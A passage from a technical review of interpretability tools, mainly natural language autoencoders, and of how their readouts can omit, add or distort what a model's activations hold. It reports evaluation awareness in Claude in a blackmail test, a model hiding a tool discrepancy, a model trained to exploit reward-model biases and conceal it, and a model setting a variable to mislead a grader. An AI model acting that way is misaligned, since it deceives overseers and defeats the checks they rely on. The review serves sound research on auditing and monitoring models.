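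The results on Pythia 160M, a small pretrained language model, were more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep their presence readable. New probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without RECAP. The increase in loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but it became substantial with 512 words. When an NLA trained on the new model mentioned a word, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The verbalizer still conveyed only part of what the probes could find, and a larger reconstructor did not close the gap.

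Dingeto therefore recommends checking the NLA's claims with the probes. The probes were also much more reliable than the reconstruction score when someone edited readouts to make false claims score well.

This protection covers only content that the developers chose in advance. For words they had not chosen, the probes did no better with RECAP than without it. When Dingeto trained the model further without the classifiers, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps, although applying the classifiers at every tenth step preserved much of it. Replacing the activations that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour, so that content had little influence on the model.

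## Audit findings drawn from readouts

An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a 4,000-token conversation could produce two million tokens of text. Auditors therefore run it on a sample of positions and have a language model condense the readouts into one statement, such as "the model suspected a test in 12% of these conversations". Condensing the readouts is another translation step that introduces its own omissions, additions and substitutions, and people who read the audit may see only the final statement.

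### Fifty readouts per transcript

AI companies test how their models behave by putting them in invented situations. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention that it has noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for this unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude didn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a readout contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

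To measure evaluation awareness with such readouts, the researchers ran the NLA on the activations at 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript. A language model then graded each readout for evaluation awareness. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the grader found it in at least one of the 50 readouts.

The hardest part was deciding which readouts should count as awareness. The grader accepted readouts that referred to a benchmark or a test and rejected those that only described the task's format or subject. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted because it refers to GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

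That figure covers only the step from the readout to the verdict, not whether the readout was right about the activation. The verbalizer is a retrained copy of Claude and has probably learned what GPQA questions look like, so it could have supplied the name itself. Even if the activation does encode a resemblance to GPQA, the model may recognise a style of question without believing that anyone is testing it, and the verdict "aware" would then count that recognition as awareness of a test.

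### How a small error rate grows

The any-of-50 rule magnifies errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share p of readouts, and errors at different positions are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| Readouts wrongly flagged | Transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 78.2% |

Real errors probably cluster, because the same subject matter runs through a whole transcript. This would make the second column too high. If all 50 readouts were right or wrong together, the two columns would be equal.

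The last row shows why 97% agreement isn't reassuring by itself. If all the disagreements were false alarms, and they were equally common everywhere, the method would flag most ordinary conversations. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it as a control on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, it flagged only two. Under the independence assumption, flagging 4% of transcripts corresponds to about one false alarm in 1,200 readouts.

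Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The readouts may have correctly identified that subject, and the error was to treat it as evidence of what the model believed.

The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. However, the 4% comes from two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% can't be distinguished from the controls. The floor may also be higher for other material, since a multiple-choice chemistry question is more likely to lead the verbalizer to mention exams than a conversation about a bug is.

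The rule can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed. Claude's responses there were thousands of tokens long, and it mentioned the test in only a small part of them. If awareness shows up in the readouts at 1% of positions, 50 random positions will miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Taking more samples would help only partly, because even the readouts for tokens right next to Claude's remark about a test contained no mention of one.

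### Three manipulations

Claude's beliefs can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changes in the right direction when the belief should change. The first of three such checks compared evaluations with real use. Besides the Claude Code transcripts, it included random user conversations and conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The flagged conversations are a harder control because they look more like alignment tests. Measured awareness was low on the controls, though not zero.

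For the second check, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matching ordinary prompt, then used it to steer the model at every layer. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measurement on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, even on benchmarks where Claude never mentioned a test.

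This steering result shows that the NLA can report the concept when it is present. It is weaker evidence about unsteered transcripts, because the researchers put the vector into the same residual stream that the NLA reads. The readouts could therefore mention a test even if the vector had no effect on the rest of the model.

Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. But the rewritten prompts also no longer looked like exam questions, so a verbalizer that only recovered the style of the nearby text would have produced the same drop, whether or not the model believed it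 was being tested.

None of the three checks includes a reader who sees only the transcript. A language model could probably tell a GPQA question from a request to fix a bug without any activations, and its score would be a baseline for measuring what the NLA adds.

The researchers claim only that the measurement and the model's belief move in the same direction, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores to compare evaluations or conditions.

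They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer sees only a single activation, so they think it is less able to add its own inferences, though they call this speculation.

### Russian answers to English questions

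Two findings from the audit of Opus 4.6 have stronger support, because the researchers could check them without the NLA.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The readouts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the mention of vodka wasn't the cause.

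They then examined five transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the readouts named each language. The language of the coming reply came up persistently, while other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. Counting is a simple way to condense readouts, and here the other languages served as a control, because a verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would have named the wrong ones too.

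In the readouts, the model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to detect faint signs of where a user comes from. The researchers searched the data and found matching examples. The readouts suggested where to look, but the finding doesn't depend on their accuracy. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test directly whether they caused it to switch languages.

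### 491 or 492

In the second case, a user gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

According to the readouts, the model worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later went back to that answer. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. The model's final answer drew on both the early result and the tool's result, but more on the early one.

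The readouts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Because no earlier readout mentioned it, the researchers think Claude noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of the arithmetic but doesn't settle whether Claude meant to deceive. A rule like any-of-50, applied to deception, would have flagged this transcript if the sample included that token, but the flag wouldn't have shown the token's position, which led the researchers to their milder reading.

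Both explanations are well supported, but an auditor might have reached them without an NLA. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues described the two behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper came out, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause of each behaviour. For the tool result, the first guess was right all 20 times. For the language switching, the faulty training data were among the first three guesses in all ten of Opus 4.1's attempts and six of Opus 4.5's. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have included hints by accident. An auditor would also still have to find out which of the five guesses was right.

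### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test auditing tools on a model with a planted secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

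An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search its training data, or use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The agent won if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing odd habits.

Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found readouts that mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining text, because they found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit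 in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected such habits to reward models.

The result is encouraging because the true answer was known and the agents had to find it. But the source of the words is uncertain. The researchers started the verbalizer from the altered model itself, so it had also learned about the Oxford study in training. It could have produced "known reward model biases" from memory when given an activation about chocolate. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the altered model had learned the same information, but it does matter for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the words came from the activation or the verbalizer. If the output still mentioned the Oxford study, the mention would have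 to come from the verbalizer.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through produced text about some of the individual biases but never about reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

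A language model graded the agents' reports. Two researchers graded 22 of them by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the audited model, because the older instructions undervalued it. This rule is reasonable when the secret is known, but in a real audit it would give credit for a confabulated readout.

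### CHIVE

The planted secret was an unusual trait that came from special training, but auditors more often want to know why an ordinary model did something odd in one conversation. In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE, an automated method for finding such behaviours and testing what causes them.

One of its examples concerns a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually described the range wrongly, for instance as 2 to 9. CHIVE works in four steps:

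1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. The prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours, such as the wrong range.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, Gemma made it in 1 of 30.
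4. A language model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

The test of interpretability tools uses only the measured results, so the agent's explanation doesn't have to be right. A second model, the predictor, reads the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (making the claim true) or by at most 15 (making it false).

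Some predictors could also question an activation oracle, read NLA readouts or look at labelled sparse autoencoder features, with up to five requests per claim. The table gives their AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
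| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also found no gain with a second target model, a target that reasons before it answers, or different numbers of requests and positions. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

### Why the tools didn't help

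The predictors did pay attention to the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "the edit has no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, which left its overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the readouts rarely connect a cause with its effect. They usually mention both the part of the prompt that the edit changes and the behaviour, but both are already in the transcript given to the predictor. A language-model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by just 0.001.

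Some readouts led the predictor to wrong answers. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals set by Twitch streamers without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The readouts described generating examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. The predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the readouts, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

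In another case, an omission from the NLA's readouts helped the predictor. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. No readout mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor correctly guessed that the reminder wouldn't help. That reasoning is risky because the readouts omit much of an activation.

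### How far the result reaches

CHIVE's results seem to contradict those of the auditing game because the two tests reward different things. In the auditing game, training the model to have a secret tends to leave traces that are unrelated to the conversation, such as an Oxford study in readouts about an omelette. An agent can succeed by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In CHIVE, the cause is a phrase in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out when it appears in the readouts. The predictor has to work out which of many ordinary phrases mattered.

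The tools' quality may also have contributed. Lek and colleagues had found that most claims from the released NLA for Gemma had no support in the text. A more accurate NLA might do better, but accuracy alone wouldn't supply the missing causal statements.

Karvonen and colleagues point out further limits. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see what happens, so the test is a proxy for harder cases where no such check exists. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. This rules out methods such as steering. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. The causal link may also be recoverable only from the model's weights, not from its activations.

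Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple mistakes or odd choices. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, discuss more elaborate behaviours. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The readouts described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Models may represent complicated behaviour like this more clearly than simple mistakes, which would make it easier for the tools to find.

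System cards also tend to make claims about beliefs, such as that a model thought its way around a permission was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues argue that these claims often imply a prediction. This example is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the action was illegitimate. Claims about evaluation awareness raise the same issue, since a readout that mentions a test doesn't show that Claude would have behaved differently without one. The researchers conclude that such tools provide only suggestive evidence for causal claims, and recommend that system cards separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.

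### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

The alternative, reading what a model writes, is also becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect activations.

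Much of the recent work by Anthropic's interpretability team has been investigating misbehaviour by Claude, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. CHIVE found no benefit from reading activations when answering questions about the context.

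## Measuring and bounding distortion in general

CHIVE tested what three tools add to a transcript, and only for one kind of question. Information theory sets some limits that apply to every translator, from the logit lens to a natural language autoencoder. These limits restrict how much information a readout can carry, but they don't determine whether it is true.

### What a readout can carry

Suppose Y is a fact about the target model, such as whether it suspects a test. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits. A yes-or-no fact that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between Y and a readout Z is the uncertainty that the readout removes:

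I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The data processing inequality states that processing a signal can't increase this amount. A translator computes Z from the activation h and from its own prior knowledge K, so

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h, K).

The formula includes K because some translators already contain information about the target. In Anthropic's auditing game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it also contained information about the invented Oxford study. If K is unrelated to the target, the limit is I(Y; h), however large or well trained the translator is.

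The inequality doesn't stop a translator from writing falsehoods. Suppose the model suspects a test in half of all conversations, and three translators report on it:

| Translator | Correct reports | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Reversed | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Ignores the activation | 50% | 0 bits |

All three translators obey the inequality. The reversed translator carries as much information as the reliable one, because someone who knew about the reversal could undo it. The last one could write pages of invented detail and still obey it, because text that carries no information can't exceed any limit.

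The same reasoning raises the question of why anyone should read activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that different sentences almost certainly give different activations. In principle, one could therefore recover the sentence from BERT's activations, so they contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* extends this to monitoring. Someone who knew the model's weights and had unlimited computing power could work out every activation from the transcript. For everyone else, activations can reveal things the transcript doesn't, such as a tendency the model acquired in training.

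If the transcript settles a fact, a reader therefore can't learn more about it from a tool's output than from the transcript. In the test where a judge had to pick the true account of a conversation, the transcript produced nearly the largest gain possible. An activation oracle's answer produced a gain of 19%, and the logit lens's word list produced at most 7%.

Even a perfect readout of a single activation may not include the cause of what the model does next, because the next layer can also use information from other positions.

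### How many bits fit in 150 tokens

Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Choosing one token from that list conveys at most log₂(152,000), or about 17.2 bits. A readout of 150 tokens can therefore carry at most

150 × 17.2 ≈ 2,580 bits.

If the computer stores each number in 16 bits, the activation takes up

3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits.

The readout can hold at most 0.72 bits per number in the activation, or 4.5% of the activation's size. Readable English can hold much less, because most token sequences are gibberish. If each token conveyed 3 bits on average, the readout's 150 tokens would carry 450 bits, less than 1% of the activation's size.

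But storage size overstates how much information an activation contains. For a fixed model, the activation depends only on the text so far. After a passage of 150 tokens, it can't hold more than about 2,580 bits either, and a readout could in principle convey all of it by quoting the passage. After 4,000 tokens, this limit rises to about 68,900 bits, so the activation could contain far more than the readout can convey. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a real model uses.

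The calculation does show that the entries of an activation vary together in patterns, which lets a few words predict many numbers. If the entries were independent, equally variable and normally distributed, the best possible FVE with R bits per number would be 1 − 2^(−2R), a standard result of information theory. With 0.72 bits per number, that is 0.63, but one of the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.70 with readouts of at most 150 tokens.

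### What an FVE of 0.7 permits

An FVE of 0.7 means the reconstruction's squared error is 30% of the activations' total variance. In the worst case, all of that error affects one concept and the reconstructor copies everything else perfectly.

Suppose a concept has its own direction, with the value +a in half of the activations and −a in the other half. Its average is 0 and its variance is a². If the reconstruction replaces the concept's value with 0, the squared error is a². If it reverses the concept, +a becomes −a and −a becomes +a, so the squared error is (2a)² = 4a². The error from reversal is therefore four times the concept's share of the variance.

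| Concept's share of variance | FVE if it vanishes | FVE if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 7.5% | 0.925 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

At an FVE of 0.7, a translator can omit a concept that accounts for up to 30% of the variance, or always give the wrong value for a two-valued concept that accounts for up to 7.5%. These shares are large, given that Gurnee and colleagues found that everything the Jacobian lens can describe accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance, beyond what random directions would explain. A translator could omit all of that and still have an FVE of about 0.9.

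Rare concepts are even easier to lose. Suppose the total variance is 100, and a suspicion of being tested shifts the activation by a squared distance of 10 in one text out of 100. A reconstructor that always leaves out this shift but gets everything else right has an average error of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Its FVE is therefore 0.999, even though it misses every case an auditor would care about.

Real reconstructors probably spread their errors over many concepts, so the worst case is unlikely. But the calculation covers only errors in the rebuilt activation, and the text can be wrong without adding to those errors, as with the toy verbalizer that swapped "dogs" and "baking".

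Lek and colleagues derive a related limit for activations rescaled to length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations that lead to a certain readout, the smallest possible average error for that readout is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Nothing else about those activations affects the best achievable score, which is why the accurate readout "horizontal" earned no credit in their example.

### Control tasks

A high score on a question with a known answer may come from the activation or from what the translator learned in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 random tags, which stayed the same in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracies on the two tasks:

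| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network and the linear probe read parts of speech almost equally well, but the network could also have memorised most of its answers. It also labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", much more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate clues (a proper name, an "s" at the end) to arrive at the plural label, which would mean that the error came from the probe and not from ELMo.

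Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to recognise the word, so that a probe can learn the word's usual tag.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the best probe available and subtracting the information that a simpler source provides. Their baseline was a list of numbers for each word that stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. By this measure, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −4.2%. The true gain cannot be negative, because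 the word can be recovered from the activation. The probe had missed information that was there, so this method's results also depend on the probe.

Control tasks are harder to interpret when the translator is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe, and its accuracy on random tags was 74%, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, which is the gap between those two accuracies, it would have been the worst probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other results. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

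Random labels also miss the main risk with activation oracles, which is that an oracle answers from facts it learned before its training as a translator. They measure only what it can memorise during that training. If an oracle has already learned that Miles Davis played the trumpet, that fact doesn't help it predict random labels, so it could look very selective while answering the real questions from memory. The no-activation control is a better test for this risk.

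Some probes need a different control because they have little opportunity to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions calculated as the difference between two average activations, then applied to new data without further training. It compares them with two controls, randomised labels and random directions, and accounts for how much each control's scores vary. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 and its control averages 0.50. If the control's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the probe is six standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence that its score is not due to luck. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the probe is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average and could have done that well by luck.

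### Usable information

Pimentel's Turkish result shows the difference between information that is present and information that an observer can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

They define usable information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer may use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that any method in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the true value of Y after seeing X. Let H_V(Y) be the same without X. The usable information is then

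I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regression with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information is the fraction of variance explained (FVE) times the total variance, so FVE for a linear reconstructor is a special case of usable information.

Suppose an activation has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and Y is whether they have the same sign. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, can't do better than giving both answers a probability of 0.5, so it gets 0 bits of usable information about Y. An observer that can multiply the entries gets 1 bit, because the product is positive exactly when the signs agree. A translator could multiply the entries and write "same sign", which even a very simple reader could use.

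The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, so a translator can make information usable that wasn't usable in the raw numbers. This makes translators worth having, but it also means a correct readout can mislead. In the example, the signs were in the activation, but the comparison may have happened only in the translator. Reporting usable information for several observers, from a linear probe up to a large language model, at least shows how much computation the decoder had to do.

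A conditional version measures what a readout adds to something the reader already has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the usable information in Z about Y beyond a variable W:

H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z)

CHIVE addressed this question with the transcript as W, but used AUC instead of bits. If a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 from the transcript alone and 0.75 with the readout, the gain for that question is log₂(0.75 / 0.60), or 0.32 bits.

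In theory the average gain can't be negative, because the best observer can ignore the readout. Real readers don't always ignore it when they should. In CHIVE, Gemini's predictions got clearly worse when it could use the NLA. A measured gain therefore depends on the reader as well as the readout, so auditors should measure it with a reader like the one who will rely on the readout.

Researchers can estimate usable information reliably from data if V is not too complex. Xu and colleagues prove that the error then usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. But the best observer in V may learn to undo a reversal, just as a reconstructor can, so measuring what people would learn requires a reader that takes the words literally.

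### Keeping the remainder in view

Scores such as FVE measure how much a tool leaves out on average. Some methods instead keep the untranslated part of a particular computation as a separate term. A simple example is the error vector e of a sparse autoencoder.

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's output. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a few terms. It approximates a function near a chosen point from the function's value and derivatives there. Suppose the last stage of a toy model squares its input, the middle-layer activation is 2 and the final activation is 3. The true output is 9.

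| Expansion around 2 | Explicit part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Value only | 4 | 5 |
| Value and slope | 4 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 8 | 1 |

The explicit part and the remainder always add up to the true output. Chen and colleagues show that the logit lens corresponds to the first row. It returns the 4 and leaves out the remainder of 5.

Researchers also expand around several points at once, which splits the output into contributions from different routes through the network. With L blocks there are up to 2^L routes, more than four billion for a model with 32 blocks, so they have to choose which to examine. Adding more terms doesn't always shrink the remainder, because the remainder also depends on the chosen points.

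In one example on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the explicit part had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's true scores and the same top token at every position. The remainder was still at least 12% of the length of the score vector, since √(1 − 0.993²) ≈ 0.12. The researchers had also tuned the weights of the routes to fit the output. Because the slope term uses the final activation (the 3 in the toy model), such a lens can show an answer at a layer that doesn't contain it yet.

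The remainder matters for Chen and colleagues' findings about safety training. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version by adding up the scores of toxic word pairs on short routes through each model. The total barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although the chat version's score on a standard toxicity test fell from 21.25 to 0. They conclude that the training hides toxic knowledge rather than erasing it. In support of this, the hardest prompts still drew toxic text from the chat model 84% of the time, compared with 88% before the training. But the word-pair totals alone can't establish the conclusion, because the training may have changed longer routes that the totals leave out.

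Attribution graphs show their omissions as separate nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a network of sparse features that imitates their outputs. On its own, this replacement had the same top next token as an 18-layer model on only half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the difference between the real and imitated outputs as error nodes, which makes the corrected version match the model exactly. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced it.

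Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% is traceable to the start. The largest version for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An alternative with a separate set of features for each layer scored almost the same for completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 for replacement, and its graphs had longer paths.

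People usually read a reduced graph, which leaves out more than the full graph does. In one case, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error nodes are most useful when they show that an explanation has failed. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A list of feature labels without error nodes would have hidden how incomplete the explanation was.

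Some omissions leave no error node, because the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. When Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. Only further investigation outside the graph found features that seem to mark the correct option.

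Exact agreement on one prompt also doesn't mean the replacement works like the model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over further layers. They also say their descriptions of features are usually much too coarse, a problem that no error node measures.

### What each test limits

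In the table, "partly" means that a test catches some errors of that kind, or catches them only under certain conditions.

| Test | Omission | Addition | Substitution | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice test | Yes, if it affects predictions | Partly | Partly | Feature labels; rare content |
| FVE | Partly | No | Partly | Truth of the text; concepts with little variance |
| Error nodes and jet remainders | Yes, by size | No | No | What the remainder contains; labels; attention patterns |
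| Probe with known answers | Yes, for the chosen concept | Yes, for the chosen concept | Yes, for the chosen concept | All other concepts; whether the model uses the information |
| Control task | No | Partly | No | Knowledge the translator had before training |
| No-activation control | No | Yes, if the translator can answer from the question | No | Answers inferred from recovered text |
| Usable information beyond the transcript | Partly | Partly | No, unless the reader takes the words literally | Questions nobody asked; whether the model did the computation |
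| Random-model control | No | Yes, for patterns that come from the text alone | No | Whether a trained model's labels are right |
| Flip audit with an independent reconstructor | No | Partly | Partly | Content the readout never mentions; claims with small effects |
| Unaltered-input control | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether the representation or the decoder lost the content; new errors caused by editing |
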